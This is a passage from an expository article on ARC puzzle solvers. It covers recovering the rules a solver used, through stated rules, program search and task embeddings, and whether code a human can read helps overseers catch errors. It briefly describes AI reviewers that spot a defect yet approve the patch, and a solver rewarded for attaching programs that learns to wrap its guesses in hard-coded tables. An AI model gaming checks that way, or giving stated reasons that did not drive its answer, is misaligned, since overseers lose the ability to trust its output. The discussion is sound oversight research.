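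The method also requires an existing reference program for the intended rule, so it can diagnose mistakes on solved problems but cannot explain an answer to a problem that nobody has solved. It reveals little about correct answers, because the unmodified reference program already reproduces them. The search would therefore not detect when the solver reaches a correct answer by an unintended rule, as Claude did with the row of colours.

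LeGris and colleagues write that the method identifies a rule the solver may have applied but does not describe how the solver inferred it. They propose adding evidence from the solving process, such as response times and eye movements for people or reasoning text for models.

### Reading what test-time training changed

Stated rules and matching programs both come from outside the computation that produced the answer. Test-time training offers a way to examine the computation itself, because it stores what the solver learned from the demonstration pairs as changes to the solver's parameters. In most solvers these changes are spread over many weights, but Vision ARC (VARC), the small vision network described earlier, also stores some in a separate task token. The token consists of 512 learned numbers, which researchers call a task embedding. In principle, the embedding determines which rule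 the rest of the network applies.

VARC's usual test-time training adjusts the task embedding and the network's weights together, but it makes little use of the embedding. Deliège, Beger and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks*, found that the embedding often stays close to its random starting values, and that fixing it at random numbers or at zero hardly lowered the score. The network can evidently store the rule in its weights without using the embedding, so examining the embedding would reveal almost nothing about the rule.

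Their remedy is to train in two steps. They first freeze the network and adjust only the embedding until the network reproduces the demonstration outputs as well as it can. Then they freeze the embedding and train the network's weights. During the first step, only the embedding can store information from the demonstration pairs. The frozen network acts somewhat like an interpreter and the embedding like a program, as in Bonnet and Macfarlane's solver, which represents a program as a list of numbers.

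The researchers tested the embeddings from the first step in several ways. For ARC-AGI-1, they presented 400 training tasks again as if they were new and checked whether each task's embedding from training was among the five closest to its new one. For tasks with known rules or concepts, they used a linear probe, a formula that predicts a label from a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers. One set of puzzles has 15 rules, made by combining two ways of moving a coloured cell and two ways of enlarging it.

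| Test | Chance | Usual training | Embedding trained alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the original among the five closest, ARC-AGI-1 | 1.3% | 6.5% | 86.25% |
| Identifying which of 16 concepts a ConceptARC task uses | 6.2% | 21.3% | 60.6% |
| Identifying which of 15 known rules a new task uses | 6.7% | 11.3% | 100% |

The ARC-AGI-1 result is the weakest evidence, as Deliège and colleagues acknowledge, because a network could recognise a memorised puzzle without representing its rule. The result for the 15 rules is stronger, since the test tasks were new. But the network had already trained on one task for each rule, so the test shows that the embedding can identify a rule seen in training, but not whether an embedding can reveal a new one.

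The two-step method did not reduce accuracy. The table gives the share of tasks that a network trained on ARC-AGI-1 solved within two attempts. Mini-ARC is a set of puzzles on five-by-five grids.

| Test tasks | Usual training | Embedding only | Embedding, then network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 53.8% | 17.2% | 55.2% |
| ConceptARC | 32.5% | 14.4% | 37.5% |
| Mini-ARC | 62.4% | 34.9% | 71.1% |

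Training in two steps is slower, and it raised the ARC-AGI-1 score by only 1.4 points. The middle column matters more for recovering a rule. The embedding alone was enough to solve 17.2% of the ARC-AGI-1 tasks, a large share given that it makes up less than 0.01% of the network's parameters. On most of the other tasks that the full method solved, the network's weights also had to change, and those changes may contain an essential part of the rule that reading the embedding would miss.

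### From an embedding to a rule that people can read

An embedding is a list of numbers, so people can interpret it only by comparing it with embeddings of tasks they already understand. Deliège and colleagues looked for the training task closest to each ARC-AGI-1 test task. The closest pair was the same puzzle under two different names. Other close pairs clearly shared a rule, such as filling in the missing part of a regular pattern, but more distant pairs were less informative.

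They also labelled 80 test tasks by hand with up to three ConceptARC concepts each. The concept of the nearest ConceptARC task was among these labels 36.3% of the time, and 60% of the time for the closest quarter of the matches. They put chance at about 6%, which is right for a task with one label, but for a task with three of the 16 labels, a random guess would succeed about 19% of the time. Their result is still well above that, but a label such as "inside and outside" does not specify a complete rule.

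Mondorf and colleagues found that models group tasks by operation, and they measured how strongly VARC's embeddings do so. In 86.2% of comparisons, a task's embedding was closer to that of a task requiring the same operation, such as recolouring, than to that of a task requiring a different one. Chance would give 50%. The figure was 70.8% for tasks sharing a ConceptARC concept. It may therefore be easier to tell from an embedding that a solver will recolour something than to tell what determines which objects it recolours.

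In a further experiment, Deliège and colleagues trained VARC on tasks that move one cell by a fixed distance, then looked for embeddings that would produce moves missing from the training set. The network could usually make a new move if it had learned enough similar moves on either side of it, but it could not go beyond the moves it had learned. For example, after it learned to move a cell one step and three steps to the right, the researchers could not find an embedding that moved the cell four steps. An embedding can only select from what the frozen network can do, so reading it works best for rules close to those seen in training.

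### What each method guarantees about the cause of an answer

In a program solver, replacing `max(x)` with `min(x)` changes the output for (8, 2, 5) from 8 to 2. Nobody has to guess which rule produced the output, although why the network wrote `max(x)` remains unexplained. The table compares this knowledge of the rule with what the recovery methods establish.

| Source of the rule | What the evidence establishes | What remains possible |
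|---|---|---|
| Program that the solver ran | The program produced the answer | The network chose the program for reasons nobody can see |
| Rule stated by the model | The rule describes the answer in more than 90% of cases | The model found the answer another way |
| Program found by search | The program gives the same answer, or nearly the same, on this input | The solver used a different rule, or none |
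| Embedding, with the network frozen | The embedding carries everything the solver learned from the demonstration pairs | The label that people read from it misses what the network uses |
| Embedding, followed by training the network | The embedding was fixed while the weights changed | The new weights hold much of the rule |

The frozen network comes closest to a program solver. If two tasks have the same test input but different demonstration pairs, any difference between the network's outputs must come from the tasks' embeddings. This doesn't show that an interpretation of the embeddings is correct, because a probe can decode "moves left" from numbers that the network doesn't use in that way. For this reason, Mondorf and colleagues describe their evidence on embeddings and other internal representations as correlational. They propose shifting a task's representation towards the group of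 representations for another operation, to see whether the model then carries out that operation.

In a similar experiment on stated rules, researchers could replace "take the largest" with "take the middle element" before the model writes its answer to (8, 2, 5), and see whether the answer changes from 8 to 2. If it stayed at 8, the written rule would not be controlling the answer. Beger and colleagues checked only whether rules and grids agreed. A program found by search can't be tested this way, because it is not part of the solver.

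However, we can test all of these rules by comparing their predictions for new inputs with the solver's answers. If "take the middle element" explains why a solver answered 2 to (8, 2, 5), the solver should answer 1 to (5, 1, 8) and 9 to (4, 9, 6). `min(x)` explains the original answer equally well but predicts 4 for the last input, so a few more answers would distinguish the two rules.

This test assumes that a direct solver follows the same rule every time, but results from Mondorf and colleagues make that doubtful. Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one of the ten test inputs on 93% of their tasks, but all ten on only 23%. If no single rule accounts for a model's answers to a task, a rule recovered from one answer predicts the next one poorly.

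## What an overseer gains from a readable program

Program solvers have an advantage regardless of their scores: an overseer can read the program that produced the answer. A direct solver can also state a rule, but it may not have used that rule to produce its answer.

An overseer who has the program can read it, run it on new inputs, edit it, and sometimes prove that it has a particular property. Rodionov mentions the first three as uses of an executable world model. Each use requires the overseer to know different things, and some are also possible with a direct solver.

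### Four uses of a program

Suppose each triple in the three-number problem lists an auction's bids in the order they arrived, and the software has to return the highest bid in each of 10,000 auctions. The owner supplies the usual two demonstration pairs, and the solver writes `x[1]`, which returns the second bid to arrive.

An overseer who reads the program can see that it picks auction winners by order of arrival and ignores the size of the bids. If they know that order of arrival shouldn't decide an auction, they can stop the program before it picks a wrong winner, without knowing who should win any particular auction.

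An overseer who can't read Python can run the program on an input where the right answer is obvious, such as (9, 1, 1). The program returns 1, and that one test exposes the unintended rule.

An overseer who sees only the output 2 for the auction (8, 2, 5) has to know that the right answer is 8 to catch the mistake. That is easy for an auction, but for a hard ARC task it means solving the task. If the first auction had been (3, 8, 5), where the second bid is also the highest, the output would have been correct, and the overseer could have noticed the mistake only when a later auction went wrong.

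An overseer can also try new inputs on a direct solver, and would learn much the same thing if it answered 1 to (9, 1, 1). But one passed test is weaker evidence about a direct solver, because it may follow a different rule on the next input. Running a program also takes almost no compute, so the overseer could try all 1,000 triples of digits.

Tests on random inputs can miss a rule that seldom goes wrong. If a program is wrong on a share q of inputs, the chance that n random tests all miss the mistake is

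(1 − q)^n

The second of three different bids is the highest one time in three, so a program that returns `x[1]` would pass five random tests only about 0.4% of the time. A program that returns 0 when all three bids are equal, and the highest bid otherwise, is wrong on only nine of the 1,000 triples, so it would pass 100 random tests about 40% of the time. A reader of the code would see the special case for ties immediately. Reading the code therefore helps most when mistakes are rare, and a direct solver has no text that offers the same guarantee.

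Replacing `x[1]` with `max(x)` is a simple edit that corrects all 10,000 auctions. With a direct solver, the owner can only add a demonstration pair, such as (8, 2, 5) with the answer 8, and hope that the solver generalizes correctly. Demonstration pairs also can't rule out the needless sort in `max(sorted(x))`, because that program gives the same output as `max(x)` on every input.

*Programming Not Only by Example* (2017) describes a tool that lets developers mark parts of a program as wanted or unwanted. In its user study, 32 developers worked in three groups, which could give feedback through examples, marks on the program, or both. Several participants became extremely frustrated when they could not rule out an unwanted operation with examples alone.

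A proof covers every input, including those that nobody tests. For instance, if only one line of an ARC program changes the grid, and that line recolours only red cells, then cells of other colours cannot change. But a proof establishes only the property that somebody thought to state. One can prove that `x[1]` always returns one of the three bids, but this does not reveal the mistake.

### User studies of synthesized programs

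These benefits depend on people looking at the program and noticing what is wrong with it. Mayer, Soares and colleagues tested this in *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example* (2015) with 29 people, all but one of whom had some programming experience. Participants extracted data from three text files by highlighting examples of what they wanted, and a program solver generalised from the examples.

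Each participant used a different interface for each file. The basic one showed only the extracted data. Another added a view of the program, paraphrased in English, with alternatives for each part. The third added clarifying questions, in which the participant chose between different ways of highlighting a passage. The researchers counted errors at 6 to 13 places per file where they expected people to make mistakes.

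| Measure | Program view | Clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer errors than with the basic interface | p = 0.06 | p = 0.01 |
| Participants who used the feature | 45% | 93% |
| Average usefulness rating, from 1 to 7 | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| More confidence in the result | no significant difference | p = 0.07 |

Mayer and colleagues call both reductions in errors significant, but the p-value for the program view is above the usual threshold of 0.05. They suggest that participants with the program view may have caught more errors because they spent longer looking at the screen. More than 50 other people dropped out before the end of the study, so those who finished may have been unusually patient.

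The clarifying questions had the better results, and they also depend on programs. The system runs several candidate programs on the user's own file, finds a passage where their outputs differ, and asks which output is right. Users get some of the benefit of explicit programs without reading code, but they still have to answer carefully. *Interpretable Program Synthesis* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) mentions an older system, Peridot, whose users tended to answer yes to every question.

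Le, Raza and colleagues (2017) observed in *Interactive Program Synthesis* that reading a synthesized program did not give people enough confidence in it, even if they could program. The paper attributes this to hard-to-read code and to users' uncertainty about what they would want in cases they had not yet seen. Clearer code would solve only the first problem. An auction owner who has never thought about tied bids may read the line that handles them and still not know whether it is right.

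Zhang and colleagues tested a different kind of transparency with 18 students, who had to produce regular expressions, patterns that match text such as valid dates. Each student did one task with an ordinary program solver and another with a version that also showed the programs it had tried and let the student steer the search. With this version, 11 of the 18 reached a correct pattern within 20 minutes, compared with 5 of 18 with the ordinary solver (p = 0.09). On the two harder tasks, the figures were 5 of 12 and 0 of 12 (p = 0.037), but the researchers singled out these tasks only after finding no significant overall difference.

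The students were helping a search that had got stuck, so their success is weak evidence of how well people catch mistakes in finished programs. An invented example in the same paper is closer to that problem. A user wants a pattern for comma-separated numbers, but all her examples of valid text contain the digits 8 and 9. The solver returns patterns such as "contains 8 or 9", and she can see at a glance that they depend on the wrong feature. Real participants, however, had trouble reading the patterns. Some misunderstood basic operations and ran out of time before they could recover.

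Drosos, Barik and colleagues found that data scientists worked significantly more effectively and efficiently with *Wrex*, a tool that turns examples into readable code. In *INTENT*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2022) had 18 people write code for TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. The participants completed more tasks, in half the time, when they could inspect and edit the solver's code. The comparison version had no visualisation or interactive features, so the gain may not come from reading the code. Finishing tasks sooner also doesn't show that people would notice a mistake in a program that seems to work.

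### Reviewing what a language model wrote

A newer experiment directly measures how well people recognise mistakes. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions written by language models. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if the output lacks a required property. Each programmer saw ten short functions, each with a description, an assertion and usually an English comment explaining the assertion. The programmers had to decide whether each assertion was correct, assuming the function was.

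The programmers accurately judged 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones, the latter about the same as guessing. Yet they were equally confident in both kinds of judgement, at around 4 on a scale that went up to 5.

One function in the experiment returns the elements two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. For [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it correctly returns [1]. The incorrect assertion compares this output with [1, 1], which keeps the repeat, so it rejects the correct answer. This mistake is easy to miss even though the code is only one line long.

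English comments did not help overall. Inaccurate or incomplete comments led to lower accuracy than exact ones, but they raised average confidence to 4.25, from 3.99 without a comment. This suggests that overseers who read only the description a solver writes before its code may approve a rule that the program does not follow.

As a rough calculation, suppose such reviewers check 1,000 fitting programs, of which 90 are wrong, in line with the 9% rate that Li and colleagues measured. If the reviewers judged programs as accurately as the programmers judged assertions, they would accept 673 correct programs and 46 wrong ones. The share of wrong programs would fall from 9% to 6.4%, but the reviewers would also have rejected 237 correct programs.

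The real figures could be better, because people may find it easier to compare a rule with coloured grids than to judge an abstract property. They could also be worse, because half of the assertions in the experiment were incorrect, and reviewers who see a mistake only once in eleven programs may pay less attention.

Many reviewers never open the code. In the 2015 study, fewer than half of the participants opened the program view. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI-written reviews of papers in Nature-family journals. One scientist remarked that a human reviewer would not have opened the raw code to find a certain problem, although the problem, if real, would have undermined the paper's main data.

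Language models can do some of this reading. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports an experiment in which Claude reviewed five functions, each with one planted bug. Claude found all five textbook bugs, such as a loop that stops one step early, in every run. A second test used bugs that were wrong only by the conventions of a particular field, such as a flat tax rate where the rules require brackets. The detection rate ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the field and the model. The samples are tiny, but the pattern makes sense, because the code for a flat tax doesn't show that the law requires something else.

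A reviewer can also notice a mistake and approve the program anyway. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) reports on models that reviewed plausible but wrong code patches. One model, Haiku, accepted 28 wrong patches at its high effort setting, and it had named the defect in 16 of those reviews. Across all the models, 163 reviews raised a specific concern and still passed the patch, compared with 106 that passed it and raised none. The models may have decided that the original request did not require the behaviour in question. Similarly, seeing that `x[1]` ignores size helps an overseer only if they also realise that size matters.

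### Objections to relying on programs

The network that wrote the program remains opaque. An overseer can't tell from `x[1]` why the network preferred it to `max(x)`, and checking one program reveals little about the next. This matters less once the program exists, because the network has no further influence on its outputs. An auction house could review the program once and use it for years. But on ARC, each task needs a new program that runs on only one or two test inputs, so the overseer would have almost as many programs to review as answers.

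Long programs can be unreadable. According to Le and colleagues, one expert user said of a synthesized program, "If you can understand this, you're a better person than I am." Designers can reduce the problem by making a solver prefer operations that people recognise. For example, a program that turns 24 into 24.00 could append ".00" or format the number with two decimal places. Formatting is easier to recognise as a rule and also works on 7.5, which appending would turn into 7.5.00. *FlashFill++* (2023) describes a spreadsheet solver built to produce readable Python code and Excel formulas, and claims better code than comparable systems. But spreadsheet rules tend to be short, unlike many in ARC-AGI-2.

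A program can also hard-code the examples. This one reproduces both demonstration pairs of the three-number problem and returns 2 for everything else:

```python
def transform(x):
    return {(2, 7, 4): 7, (1, 9, 3): 9}.get(x, 2)
```

The filter accepts a hard-coded program, but a reader can reject it within seconds, so hard-coding is partly an argument for reading programs. Subtler cases are harder to judge. A reader of the false-positive program that counted purple cells to choose a colour would be suspicious of its unexplained cut-offs, but could not be sure that the designer hadn't intended them.

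More seriously, a clear program may implement the wrong rule. An overseer who thinks the answer is the largest number will approve `max(x)` even if the designer meant the largest odd number. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 8 of the 18 students started with a wrong idea of the solution. Reading helps most when the overseer knows something that the demonstration pairs leave out. The owner of a spreadsheet, for example, knows what its columns mean, while someone looking at an ARC task usually has only the same few grids as the solver.

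Finally, a program may call a neural network, as it would in the mixed language that Li's team favours. A line in such a program might read:

```python
kept = [s for s in shapes if looks_horizontal(s)]
```

The overseer can see that the program keeps the horizontal shapes, but not how `looks_horizontal` decides which shapes are horizontal. Rocha and colleagues' argument about approximate components implies that this line is only as reliable as the network it calls, but parts of the output computed without the network do not inherit its errors. The overseer can also test `looks_horizontal` separately on a few hundred labelled shapes, which is easier than testing a network that performs the whole task. Such a program is less transparent than ordinary code but more transparent than a direct solver.

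### Answers that come without a program

When an ensemble uses the direct solver only for tasks where the program search fails, an overseer has no executable rule to inspect for any of the direct solver's answers.

The ensemble keeps every correct answer from the program solver, so its other correct answers must come from the direct solver. In an early system by Li and colleagues, the direct solver supplied 7.72 percentage points of the ensemble's published score of 26.50%, so 29% of the correct answers had no program for an overseer to read. In the largest system, the share was 33%.

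The answers without a program are also much less reliable. The table uses an assumed error rate of 9% for tasks with a fitting program. Li's team measured that rate for sampled programs, not for whole tasks, so the figures are approximate. The last column gives the largest penalty for a wrong answer at which answering is still worthwhile, if a correct answer has a benefit of 1. For an accuracy of p, this penalty is p / (1 − p).

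| System and answers | Share of tasks | Accuracy | Highest acceptable cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early system, with a program | 21% | 91% | 10.1 |
| Early system, without a program | 79% | 10% | 0.11 |
| Largest system, with a program | 42% | 91% | 10.1 |
| Largest system, without a program | 58% | 32% | 0.47 |

ARC doesn't penalise wrong answers, so a solver should always answer. If a wrong answer did as much harm as a correct one did good, even the largest system should abstain whenever it had no program. But it would then lose a third of its correct answers. The losses would be heaviest on visual judgements and other rules that are awkward to code, where programs do worst, so the system would be of little use for that kind of work.

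When an answer has no program, developers can label it, send it to a person, or let the program search run longer on that task. They can also accept only those direct answers that agree across transformed versions of the task, although this check misses mistakes that the solver repeats in every version.

Programs also help a solver decide when to abstain. Rocha and colleagues argue that a system can establish what its examples leave undecided only if it commits to a definite class of exact rules. Suppose "take the largest", "take the middle element" and "take the largest odd number" are the only rules in the class that fit the demonstration pairs. All three give 9 for (1, 9, 4), so the pairs settle that case. For (8, 2, 5) they give 8, 2 and 5, so the solver should abstain or ask for another example. In one of their tests, on a mathematical curve, finding the exact rule settled 56.3% of the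 queries far from the training data, while groups of neural networks were confidently wrong on those queries. The guarantee depends on the choice of class, since a fourth rule outside it could also fit the pairs but give a different answer for (1, 9, 4).

If developers reward a solver for attaching a program to every answer, it can learn to wrap a direct prediction in code. For example, a table that maps (2, 7, 4) to 7, (1, 9, 3) to 9 and (8, 2, 5) to 8 reproduces the demonstration pairs and returns whatever the network predicted for the test input. It would count as a fitting program, but an overseer could learn nothing from it about any other input. The overseer could detect this by running the program on a new triple, because the table would have no entry for it.

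The coverage problem is smaller in stronger systems. Of the ARC-AGI-2 test inputs for which Land's solver produced all its candidates and at least one was correct, only 12% had no correct program. The problem could return on tasks that are harder or less like code, where people would most want help checking answers.

### An experiment to measure the advantage

None of these studies compares reviewers who see a program with reviewers who see a stated rule or only an output. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for related research on people who review AI-written code, including controlled studies of fatigue, confidence that does not match accuracy, and automation bias (trusting a machine's suggestions too readily).

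A fair comparison would need the same tasks and the same error rate for every group of reviewers. Researchers could collect ARC tasks on which a program solver and a direct solver gave the same answer, including both correct and wrong answers. All reviewers would see the demonstration pairs, the test input and the answer. One group would see only these, a second would also see the direct solver's stated rule, and a third would also see the program. Any difference in how often the groups caught wrong answers would come from the extra information. Wrong answers that two solvers share may be unusual mistakes, so the researchers should check the result on a second set of tasks where the solvers' answers need not match, matching the error rates by hand.

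For each task, the reviewers should say whether the answer is right and whether they would trust the solver on further inputs. The second question matters because an unintended rule can produce a correct answer. The researchers could score the reviewers' responses to it by running both solvers on ten fresh test inputs per task, as Mondorf's team did for direct solvers.

Two more groups of reviewers would help separate the benefit of reading the code from the benefit of running it. One group could run the program on five inputs of their choice without seeing its code, and the other could give five inputs to the direct solver. If both groups did as well as the people who read the code, most of the advantage would come from being able to test a solver, and programs would matter mainly because they take little compute to run and give consistent results. It would also be useful to hide the program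 behind a button for some reviewers and measure how many choose to open it.

The experiment would need to be larger than most of the earlier ones. Suppose reviewers catch 49% of wrong answers without a program, as the programmers did with incorrect assertions, and 64% with one. Each group would need about 170 judgements of wrong answers to give the experiment an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance threshold. At five wrong answers per reviewer, that would take at least 34 reviewers per group, and probably more, because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other. With a realistic error rate of 9%, each reviewer would need to judge about 55 answers to see five wrong ones. That would take far longer, but it would also show whether reviewers' attention fades when mistakes are rare.

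The choice of tasks could decide the outcome. On easy puzzles, a program would add little, because reviewers can work out the answer themselves and compare it with the solver's. The most informative tasks are those that reviewers often fail to solve but whose rule they can judge right or wrong once they see it. Spreadsheet problems from the reviewers' own work would make a useful second set, because the reviewers know what the data means, information the solver lacks.
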